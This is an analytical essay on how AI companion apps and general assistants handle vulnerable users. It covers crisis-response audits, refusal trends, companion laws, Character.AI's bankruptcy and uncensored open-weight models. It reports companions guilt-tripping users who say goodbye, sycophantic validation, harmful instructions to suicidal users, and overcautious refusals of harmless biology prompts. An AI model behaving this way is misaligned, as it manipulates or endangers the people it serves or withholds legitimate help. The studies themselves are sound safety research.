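Companion apps responded to suicidal users much worse than most general assistants did in the most direct comparison so far, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a language model play six people in crisis, including teenagers and an elderly person, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants. Another model, GPT-5.4, then flagged harmful replies, such as those that endorsed a user's harmful beliefs, drew the user away from other people or gave dangerous instructions.

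| System | Harmful flags per conversation |
|---|---|
| Companion apps (average) | 15.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 |

The Gemini figure is calculated from the four assistants' average of 5.0. The companions ranged from 12.0 to 17.4 flags, so Grok scored about the same as the best companion. xAI also sells companions, and Grok's score could mean that looser limits are spreading from one product to the other. But the result would look the same if xAI preferred fewer limits in all its products.

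The flags don't simply count missing refusals, because deflecting also counts as harmful and a curt refusal could therefore worsen a chatbot's score. The flag closest to a missing refusal is giving harmful instructions. Companion apps did this more often with users who had begun planning suicide, when a refusal matters most, than with users who were only thinking about it. GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as GPT-5.5 and may have rated it too leniently, but that can't explain why Claude did slightly better than GPT-5.5.

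*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports similar problems with Replika. When simulated users disclosed self-harm, food restriction, drug use or violent fantasies, Replika often mirrored the disclosure or treated it as normal instead of redirecting the user. Neither study tested whether a companion would help its user spy on a former girlfriend, so they provide little evidence about refusals that protect other people.

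### Four weeks with GPT-4.1

Transcripts from real users give a more mixed picture. Chu, Wu and colleagues analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026). Users of Character.AI and Replika donated some of the transcripts, and the rest came from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks, with memory between sessions and minimal instructions to the model.

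Chu and colleagues wanted to estimate each chatbot's response policy, meaning how likely it is to give each kind of reply to each kind of message. They used a language model to sort users' messages into five types, such as distress with an outside cause or a request for help, and the chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice, follow-up questions and emotional validation. One reply type combines boundary-setting, pushback and referral to outside help.

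The simplest way to estimate a policy would be to count which replies follow which messages. Chu and colleagues instead used inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and works back to a reward that would explain it. The method treats the chatbot as if it earned a reward for giving reply type *a* to message type *s*. It also estimates how each reply affects what the user says next. It then looks for the rewards that best fit the transcripts and converts them into probabilities:

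π(a | s) ∝ exp Q(s, a)

Here π is the policy, and Q is the reward for the reply plus the expected value of what follows. If Q is one point higher for advice than for validation, the chatbot is exp(1), or about 2.7, times as likely to give advice as validation. The rewards only describe how the whole product behaves and don't reveal what its developer rewarded in training. Where data were plentiful, the results were almost the same as those from simple counting. The method was more useful for rare kinds of message.

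The share of GPT-4.1's turns that set a boundary, challenged what the user said or referred them elsewhere rose from 0.97% in the first week to 2.50% in the fourth. Boundary-setting made up 55% of the increase, referral 37% and pushback 8%. This split is uncertain because the first week had only 21 replies of these three kinds, and pushback's share rises to 23% when the early and late weeks are pooled. GPT-4.1 also asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions each week.

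The true rates are probably higher, because the language model that sorted the replies found only about a third of those that human coders put in this category. When Chu and colleagues had a different model sort the GPT-4.1 conversations, the rate rose from 2.9% to 6.0%. The upward trend therefore seems real, but the true rates are unclear.

This result is modest evidence against the idea that a continuing relationship weakens a chatbot's boundaries. But the test involved one general assistant, which OpenAI had replaced with GPT-5 by August 2025. It also followed the same model over several weeks, whereas the main worry is that a company will replace its model with a more compliant one.

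Chu and colleagues' counts also allow a rough comparison with the companion apps, assuming that half of all turns were the chatbot's.

| Chatbot | Replies in the combined category | Pushback | Boundary-setting | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | about 1.9% | 17% | 28% | 54% |
| Character.AI | about 7.0% | 64% | 12% | 6% |
| Replika | about 1.2% | 54% | 30% | 11% |

The last three columns break down the replies in the first column, except for some that were unclear. Character.AI's characters resisted users more often than GPT-4.1 did, mostly by disagreeing with them. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Liao and colleagues' results, since a character can argue with users about other topics and still respond badly to a suicidal user.

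The comparison is weak, however. Donors chose which transcripts to share, and the Character.AI transcripts cover 112 different characters, some of which may have been written to be argumentative. Most of Replika's turns come from a few very long conversations. Chu and colleagues treat these as differences between datasets as much as between products.

### Companions that resist goodbyes

Some companions don't accept limits that users set. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. The study checked 200 responses from each app for manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at a secret or ignoring the goodbye.

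| App | Manipulative responses to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% without Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. GPT-4o played the user, although the paper's abstract describes the goodbyes as real. Each conversation lasted only four exchanges before the goodbye, so the results show how the apps respond to new users. Chai is known to have trained for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, so such training doesn't always produce companions that try to keep users from leaving.

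De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. People who got a polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages, while those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. In another experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive, an effect that a company would miss if it measured only the length of conversations.

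Chen and Hiniker's interviewees describe similar behaviour in longer relationships. One companion told its user not to wear a dress to a party. When another user was visiting her boyfriend, her companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else.

These companions readily say no, but their refusals serve the app's interests or the drama of the roleplay and don't protect anyone. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, one chatbot reply to a user's goodbye was "No, you're not going." An audit that counted every disagreement as pushback could credit a companion for this reply. Some of Character.AI's apparent resistance in Chu and colleagues' data may be similar, although nobody has checked.

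### General assistants in the role of companion

Looser boundaries could also appear in general assistants when people treat them as friends. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote 368 prompts based on Reddit posts about emotional bonds with ChatGPT. In some, users declare love for the chatbot, and in others they say it understands them better than people do. The researchers sent the prompts to Gemma 3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and used another model to score the replies.

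All four models encouraged companionship more often than they mentioned that they are software, suggested human support or otherwise maintained boundaries. Gemma leaned most towards companionship and Phi-4 least. Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship. But when users described problems such as loneliness or grief, it was among the least likely to set a boundary.

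Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable. This is worrying, but the finding depends partly on what counts as a boundary. They treat follow-up questions that prolong a conversation as a way to retain users, while Chu and colleagues treat a decline in follow-up questions as a loss of useful engagement. The same caring question could therefore count against a chatbot in one study and in its favour in the other. INTIMA, the benchmark Kaffee and colleagues use, also tests single replies from models now more than a year old and includes no companion apps.

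Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers 131,484 real conversations in which people sought emotional or personal support. Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the conversations about companionship, counselling, coaching or personal advice. Anthropic counts both refusals and challenges to what the user says as pushback. Claude usually pushed back for safety reasons, for example when someone asked for dangerous weight-loss advice.

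A low rate of pushback doesn't mean weak boundaries, because most people seeking advice ask for nothing harmful. The figure is also hard to compare with Chu and colleagues' results, which count replies. If 2% of replies set a boundary, and these were spread evenly, about 30% of conversations with 18 replies would contain at least one:

1 − 0.98¹⁸ = 0.30

Chu and colleagues also count referrals, so the gap between 10% and 30% isn't evidence that Claude is more compliant than GPT-4.1. Anthropic's figure covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

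In a later study, Anthropic analysed one million conversations, about 6% of which sought personal advice, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the advice conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Some of this gap may arise because people argue more about difficult questions. Anthropic responded by training Claude on invented relationship problems in which users apply the same kinds of pressure. So at least one developer treats giving in to users as a fault to correct, even though users may like it.

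### When the user turns down help

A more recent study tested general assistants under the kind of pressure a companion faces. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user began each conversation by disclosing suicidal thoughts. Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. The user then declined, for instance saying "you're the only one I can actually talk to", and kept declining until the chatbot stopped recommending help or the user had declined ten times. Afterwards, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

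Nepal and colleagues measured persistence as how many times the user could say no and still get another recommendation. The average ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The study found no clear difference between the companies' flagship models, cheaper models and models with downloadable weights, but 17 chatbots are too small a sample to rule out a difference.

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Asked about safety after a refusal | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
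|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 2% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 97% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 97% | 83% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 98% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 91% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 76% |

The middle column gives the share of replies, and the other two give the share of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped recommending help almost immediately, but it asked about the user's safety in every reply until the subject changed. Gemini kept recommending help but hardly ever asked about safety. How long a model keeps recommending help is therefore a poor measure of safety by itself. Claude Sonnet 5 was the safest model in Liao and colleagues' test, but it also soon stopped recommending help in this one.

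Even so, chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is the role of a companion. Chatbots urged the user to seek help in 8,818 replies. They asked what was stopping the user, as a trained helper would, in only 2% of those replies.

The newer version persisted less in all five pairs of consecutive versions that Nepal and colleagues could compare. Persistence fell by about half in both OpenAI pairs and slightly in the Gemini pair, while the Claude models were already close to zero. Because the script was identical, the comparison is close to a test for erosion. But a chatbot that stops recommending a helpline hasn't agreed to a harmful request, so the fall isn't a loss of warranted refusals.

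Users who have already declined a helpline would presumably welcome not being given the number again, so their dislike of such replies may be one cause of the change. Developers may also have decided that repeating the number drives people away, a concern similar to Ni and Yang's about abrupt refusals. Nepal and colleagues' data can't distinguish these explanations, and nobody has tested whether repeating the number or dropping it leads more people to get help.

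### Whether assistants refuse less than before

If looser limits have spread to general assistants, newer versions should refuse fewer of the requests they ought to refuse. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks chatbots every two weeks to repeat the text of the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. In 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 refused 1.2%.

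This looks like a large drop, but 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the length of the text as a reason, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the two models are almost the same:

GPT-4.1: 3.9% × (1 − 0.698) = 1.2%

GPT-5: 1.2% × (1 − 0.052) = 1.1%

Nearly all of the change came from GPT-5 refusing less often to copy long passages. Because Wikipedia text is mostly harmless, few of the lost refusals can have been warranted.

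Dai and colleagues also found that refusals sometimes increased without an announcement. Over two weeks in August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion in September, as Texas was passing a law on abortion pills. Companion users are unlikely to have caused these changes, whether or not politics did.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares harmful output from older and newer models. The newer GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer stock refusals than their predecessors, Mistral's Pixtral models gave slightly fewer, and the newer Qwen model gave more. These results are closer to what we would expect if refusals were eroding, but the same pattern would appear if a model replaced its stock refusals with safe and useful answers.

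Claude has become stricter about biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested three successive versions of Claude Opus on the same 141 research prompts. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved alike, but 4.7 refused 23 prompts that the earlier versions had answered and answered none that they had refused. Of those 23 prompts, 21 were harmless and two were borderline. Anthropic's model therefore became more cautious without getting better at catching harmful requests, whereas pressure from users would be expected to make it less cautious.

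Current models still distinguish fairly well between obviously harmless and obviously harmful requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models refused at most 3% of prompts in three older tests for overcaution, and between 60% and 98% of prompts in collections of harmful requests. They did worse on newer tests made of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusing between 15% and 45% of prompts in one of them.

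A single refusal rate can also hide whether the model or an external filter refused. On another test of overcaution, an external filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model declined a further 6.2%.

Refusal rates also depend on the counting method. GPT-5 mini's rate was 32.8% in a search for typical refusal phrases, but 20.9% when a judge assessed the whole reply. The phrase search underestimated the rate for Opus 5. Dai and colleagues also relied on phrases, but they compiled each model's list after reading its replies. They excluded cases where a model quietly changed or omitted text, which they describe as an increasingly common strategy in newer models such as GPT-5, so their figures may understate how often GPT-5 withholds something.

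Results can even differ between two ways of reaching the same model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate the reliability of a pseudoscientific claim about human populations. The model refused all 15 times on Anthropic's website but never through the programming interface that developers use. Nepal and colleagues tested their chatbots through such an interface, so the apps people use may behave differently.

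### Why the audits can't show cause

None of these audits compares the same model before and after a company tuned it for engagement. Replika and Claude differ in their underlying models, instructions, filters and users, and any of these could explain why one holds a boundary better than the other. Successive versions of an assistant also differ in many ways.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. Kireyev points out that businesses using another company's model through a fixed interface can't A/B test its refusals, and that ethical and practical concerns limit such tests at the leading AI companies. Meta could make the comparison with its companion characters, but *CharacterFlywheel* gives figures only for mistaken refusals.

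A company could avoid most of the ethical difficulty by leaving real users out of the test. It would save a copy of the model just before engagement tuning, train a second copy for the same length of time on data unrelated to users' reactions, and send the same harmful requests to both copies and to the tuned model. If only the tuned model refused less, engagement tuning would be the likely cause. To find out whether companion users in particular caused the effect, the company would have to repeat the tuning without their conversations.

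## Law, liability and the move to unfiltered services

Since late 2025, legislators, regulators and bereaved families have pressed AI companion companies to make their products refuse more, and several companies have done so. Most of this pressure concerns children and people at risk of suicide. An adult who isn't in crisis can still find a companion that declines almost nothing, and people who dislike the new limits can look for a service without them.

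### What the laws require

New York's companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Australia's codes on age-restricted material mostly took effect in March 2026, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. China's rules came into force in July, as Harrison Dupré (2026) describes in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions*. The table lists the main duties that affect refusals and interruptions.

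| Place | For all users | Extra duties for minors |
|---|---|---|
| California | Prevent suicide and self-harm content; refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service; disclose that the companion is AI if a reasonable person could be misled | Remind them every three hours to take a break; take reasonable steps against sexually explicit images and against telling them to engage in sexual conduct |
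| New York | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service; state at the start and every three hours that the companion isn't human | None |
| China | Warn the user's emergency contact if the user seems to be in a mental crisis | No relationships with AI |
| Australia | No child sexual abuse material | No access to pornography or self-harm material |

Few of these duties require a companion to decline a request. The clearest case in California is that operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, for adults as well as children. New York's law mostly requires interruptions, and a companion can largely satisfy it by giving a crisis line's number when needed and reminding users every three hours that it isn't human.

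California's protection for minors is also narrower than it sounds. It covers only explicit images and direct encouragement to engage in sexual conduct, and it applies only when the operator knows that the user is a minor. A written erotic scene without such encouragement arguably falls outside it.

Neither American law on AI companions requires them to turn down an adult's erotic advance, disagree with a bad plan or refuse to help read a former girlfriend's messages. Other laws may punish the user for spying on her, but these two don't address it. A company could therefore comply fully with both and still sell a companion that refuses adult users only when they ask for help harming themselves.

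It is also unclear how many people the two laws protect, because much companion use happens on general assistants that may fall outside their definitions. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) sets out both definitions. California's covers a chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. New York's covers one that remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a conversation about personal matters. Both exempt customer-service bots and products marketed for efficiency or technical help, and California also exempts characters in video games and standalone voice assistants. A general assistant with a memory might meet these definitions, but its maker could argue that it is a productivity tool.

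JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, concludes that lawmakers shouldn't distinguish between companions and other chatbots that people use for companionship. It counts almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026. Sixteen of those states had passed laws by the end of July. Ten of the bills that passed have provisions for minors. One reason is a White House executive order that discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but exempted child safety.

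JCOTS recommends that Virginia protect all users from extreme harms and regulate design features instead of content. The features it links to emotional harm include sycophancy and techniques for prolonging conversations. Such a law would cover adults and address companions that fail to push back, which rules about forbidden content can't do. But the commission accepts that there is still little evidence that these features cause harm across the population, so the law would partly be an experiment.

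China's rules go furthest in treating attachment as the problem. Harrison Dupré reports that the government wants to curb emotional dependence on chatbots, partly because it fears that people with agreeable AI partners won't marry or have children. A December 2025 draft of the rules would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way for users to leave. These requirements would have addressed companions that try to keep users from leaving, but they wouldn't have made companions refuse more requests.

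### Australia questions four apps

On October 16, 2025, Australia's regulator sent legal notices to Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi. The notices required each company to explain how it had protected children between July and September that year, but didn't order the companies to refuse anything.

The answers are rare evidence of what companion apps do when few rules force them to act. None of the four had robust age checks. When users mentioned self-harm, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi didn't direct them to help, and Chub AI didn't check for such mentions at all. If the three apps treated New Yorkers the same way, they would have had to do more to comply with the law that took effect there in November, even though the duty it imposes is modest.

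Several companies reported improvements to eSafety, which doesn't assess how well their tools work. Chai was introducing a system to refuse or redirect messages about self-harm and child sexual abuse. Nomi added a hidden instruction telling each companion to reject child sexual abuse material and encouragement of self-harm. Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia and ended open-ended chat there for under-18s. It was also facing lawsuits in the United States, so its changes can't be attributed to the Australian regulator alone.

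Most of these changes affect instructions, filters or access to the app, so a company can easily reverse them or limit them to one country. Chai, for example, stopped offering free chat in Australia in March 2026.

Chub AI left Australia by blocking Australian users on October 1. The regulator was already in contact with companion companies, but the formal notice came two weeks later. Before the block, Australians searching for some characters had seen the message "By law, some content is restricted in your country. Please use a VPN". A VPN disguises a user's location, so the company was telling users how to get around the restriction it had applied.

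### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI is the best test so far of whether a large companion company can survive after tightening its limits. In October 2025, it began restricting under-18s' access to open-ended chat, and over several months it ended that access completely. In January 2026, it settled several lawsuits by families who blamed its chatbots for teenagers' suicides or self-harm, so no court decided whether the company was responsible. One of the lawsuits concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with a character.

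Nine months later, on October 12, 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In its public statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The accounts suggest that safety did not ruin the business.

The best evidence is a sworn declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams, which Rijo (2026) summarises in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. Adams put revenue at $5.3 million in August 2026, of which $2.8 million came from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. The company was still losing about $8 million to $9 million a month. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media's report on the same declaration, adds that it spent $56.1 million on computing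 and $19.7 million on salaries and benefits from January to August. That gives an average monthly cost of:

($56.1 million + $19.7 million) / 8 = $9.5 million

Character.ai's best month brought in $5.3 million. Even without legal costs, it would have been losing more than $4 million a month on computers and staff alone. This fits the company's position, as Koebler (2026) describes it in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

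The limits on under-18s explain even less of the loss. State attorneys general say 2.1 million of the company's 21 million-plus American accounts belonged to minors. If those minors had brought in about a tenth of revenue, removing them would have cost the company roughly $0.6 million a month. Some children lie about their age, so the true share may be much higher. But even at a third, the lost revenue would have been about $2.7 million a month, less than a third of the loss, and the company would have saved the cost of serving minors.

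The timing also suggests that the limits weren't the main cause. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* describes talks with investors a few months after a new chief executive arrived in June 2025, apparently before the limits began. Total revenue peaked in August 2026, long after they had started. Revenue might have grown faster without the limits, but they clearly didn't make it collapse.

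Lawsuits probably hurt Character.AI more by making it harder to raise money than through legal bills. According to Bot Mutiny, Koebler argues that many AI companies have similar costs but keep raising money or can subsidise chatbots with advertising revenue. Character.AI's running costs seem to have made it dependent on new investment, and Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators scared investors away. The declaration can't show whether investors would have rescued the company if it had faced no lawsuits.

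The bankruptcy also weakens the common assumption that a companion company automatically profits from users who can't stop talking, since every extra message costs money to generate. Adams said that active users spent an average of about two hours a day on the app. Based on his figure of 12 million monthly users, computing cost about 58 cents per user per month in 2026, while revenue was about 44 cents even in the best month. However, advertising strengthens the incentive to keep users talking, and Character.AI's monthly advertising revenue had grown fivefold in 13 months.

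The app will probably survive under a new owner. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder, at more than $32 million. The News International reports that $24.7 million of the bid is cash. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Investors had valued the business at $1 billion in 2023. The court had scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, 2026.

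Attorneys general have used the sale to push for terms on child safety, age checks and privacy. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 of them moved to block the sale. The company now says that no accounts or data of under-18s will go to the buyer. But a November draft of the sale contract left out all nine conditions the states had set, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain the app's safety standards. The new owner will need to turn around a money-losing app, and unless the court makes such promises binding, it could loosen limits for adults without breaking the companion laws.

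### Lawsuits over ChatGPT

Lawsuits can address behaviour that the companion laws don't cover. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

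Some of these allegations concern a chatbot's failure to refuse, as when it assists with suicide. Others, such as encouraging delusions, are closer to sycophancy. Both kinds can involve adults. If the states win, an overly compliant chatbot could become expensive for its developer even where no statute specifies what it must refuse. The Raine family's disputed claim that OpenAI loosened its rules to keep people talking would have a similar effect if it succeeded.

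The threat of liability is less precise than a statute, so a company that fears a lawsuit may refuse harmless questions about health, or give someone in distress the kind of abrupt refusal that Ni and Yang warn against. The lawsuits are recent and unresolved, so they are evidence of growing pressure on OpenAI but not yet of any change in how often ChatGPT refuses.

### Letting Claude end a conversation

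In August 2025, Anthropic went beyond refusals by giving Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer app in rare, extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. Examples included requests for sexual content involving minors and for information that would help someone carry out large-scale violence.

Anthropic's main reason was the possible welfare of the model. It said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but wanted inexpensive ways to reduce the risk of harming it. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a consistent aversion to harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content. It also tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. This behaviour doesn't establish that the model feels anything.

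Claude is supposed to end a chat only as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic told it not to end chats when someone might be at immediate risk of harming themselves or others. This exception avoids the kind of abandonment that Ni and Yang describe, and it means the feature does little for users in crisis.

Claude's ability to end a conversation bears directly on the objection that an AI companion can't leave. Once Claude has ended a conversation, nothing the user says there can bring Claude back. But the user can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, so Claude's ability to leave is much weaker than a human partner's.

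The feature is also weak evidence that a company can resist demand for compliance. Anthropic expected almost no ordinary users to notice it, so the company gave up very little business. A companion app that let its characters leave abusive users would be a stronger test, because some of those users might be paying customers.

### App stores and card payments

Apple and Google could pressure companion apps by refusing to list them or giving them strict age ratings. So far, their ratings have been a poor safeguard. Rijo cites a study by the advertising-quality company Deepsee.io, which found that 60% of 4,346 companion apps had ratings that made them accessible to minors. More than a thousand listings in Apple's store were rated 4+, the mildest rating. Of 306 apps available in both stores, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ in Apple's store.

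These differences are unsurprising, because the ratings are based on what developers declare about their own apps. The differences show that a store's rating is a poor guide to what a companion will refuse, but not that all the apps are explicit.

Australia has started to give app stores legal duties too. The stores had until September 9, 2026 to assess their obligations, which include age checks for apps rated for adults only. Apple had announced stricter checks there in February. eSafety notes that Apple's earlier checks applied only when parents turned on parental controls. Like most of the laws, the stricter checks keep children out of adult apps but leave the apps free to comply with adults' requests.

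Card payment firms may have more influence over what adults can get. In May 2025, Civitai, a website for sharing AI image models, lost its card processor because it hosted explicit content. That case didn't involve companions, but an explicit companion app that depends on subscriptions would be vulnerable to the same pressure, which a payment firm can apply without any new law.

### Users who go elsewhere

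Critics of these limits can reply that demand won't disappear. If Character.AI and ChatGPT refuse, people may move to smaller services that don't, where nobody looks for signs of a crisis. Chub AI's advice to use a VPN shows how easily users can get around a restriction. Chen and Hiniker's interviewee who switched to Kindroid made this kind of move.

Spending on such services is growing. Romantic and adult companion apps took in $162.8 million in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo. A year earlier, the research firm Appfigures put half-year revenue for all companion apps at $82 million. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps made $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023. If the second quarter was similar and the figures cover comparable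 apps, romantic and adult apps now account for roughly half of companion app revenue.

This growth doesn't show that refusals drove people away from other apps. It may have come from new customers or from existing ones paying more. Average revenue per download had already more than doubled between 2024 and mid-2025. A romantic app can also have firm limits on violence or self-harm. To show that users switched, researchers would need to follow people who left a filtered app and see where they went.

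Use of the less filtered apps still seems low among children. In eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 5% had ever used Character.AI, compared with 1% for Chai, 0.4% for Chub AI and 0.3% for Nomi. About 2% had used a companion app meant for adults. The survey asked about any past use, so it can't show whether children moved to the other apps after Character.AI shut them out. But 0.4% would mean that about 10,000 of Australia's 2.5 million children that age had used Chub AI, a serious number for a service that didn't check for self-harm.

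Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to regulate. Some people alter them to refuse less and share the results. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj identified more than 8,000 such models in a public repository. In tests, 20 representative ones complied with an average of 80% of unsafe requests, compared with about 19% for unmodified models. Laws aimed at operators do little to restrict someone who runs one of these models at home, since there may be no operator to sue and no app store that could remove the model.

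The number of modified models is a poor measure of how many people use them. Many are near-copies of each other, and people download them for fiction, research and programming as well as companionship. Running one at home also takes more effort than opening an app, but a company can do that work for its customers. Members of an online community had fine-tuned every model that Chub AI reported using, and the company had tuned more than half of them further itself. These models may not all have been altered to refuse less, but a service like this can bring community models to people who would never install one.

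If the users who most dislike refusals leave mainstream services, those companies might find it easier to keep refusals, because these users' bad ratings would no longer enter the training data. Or managers might loosen the limits to win them back. OpenAI's decision to shelve its adult mode suggests that some companies are willing to leave part of this market to others.

Refusals can also become rarer when users move to unfiltered services, even if no model changes. Suppose mainstream services refuse 90% of the requests they should refuse, and unfiltered services refuse 10%. If 5% of such requests move to unfiltered services, the average refusal rate falls only to 86%. But the users who move may be the ones who make the most harmful requests. If a third of the most harmful requests move, the average refusal rate for those requests falls to about 63%. The harm from the extra answers would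 be much the same as if a model's refusals had weakened.

The argument that safeguards push users to unfiltered services is strongest for adults who want explicit material, because they know what they want and can compare services. It is much weaker for a person who becomes suicidal while talking to a companion they already trust. That person is unlikely to be looking for an app with fewer safeguards, and leaving would mean giving up the companion. A refusal or referral in that conversation can help even if determined users can get around it.

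Researchers could measure displacement directly in Australia by comparing its visits to unfiltered companion services before and after March 2026 with visits from similar countries that introduced no such rules. They would need to allow for VPNs, which make Australian users appear to be abroad. A survey asking former users of Chai and Chub AI what they use now would help to account for users missing from the visit data.
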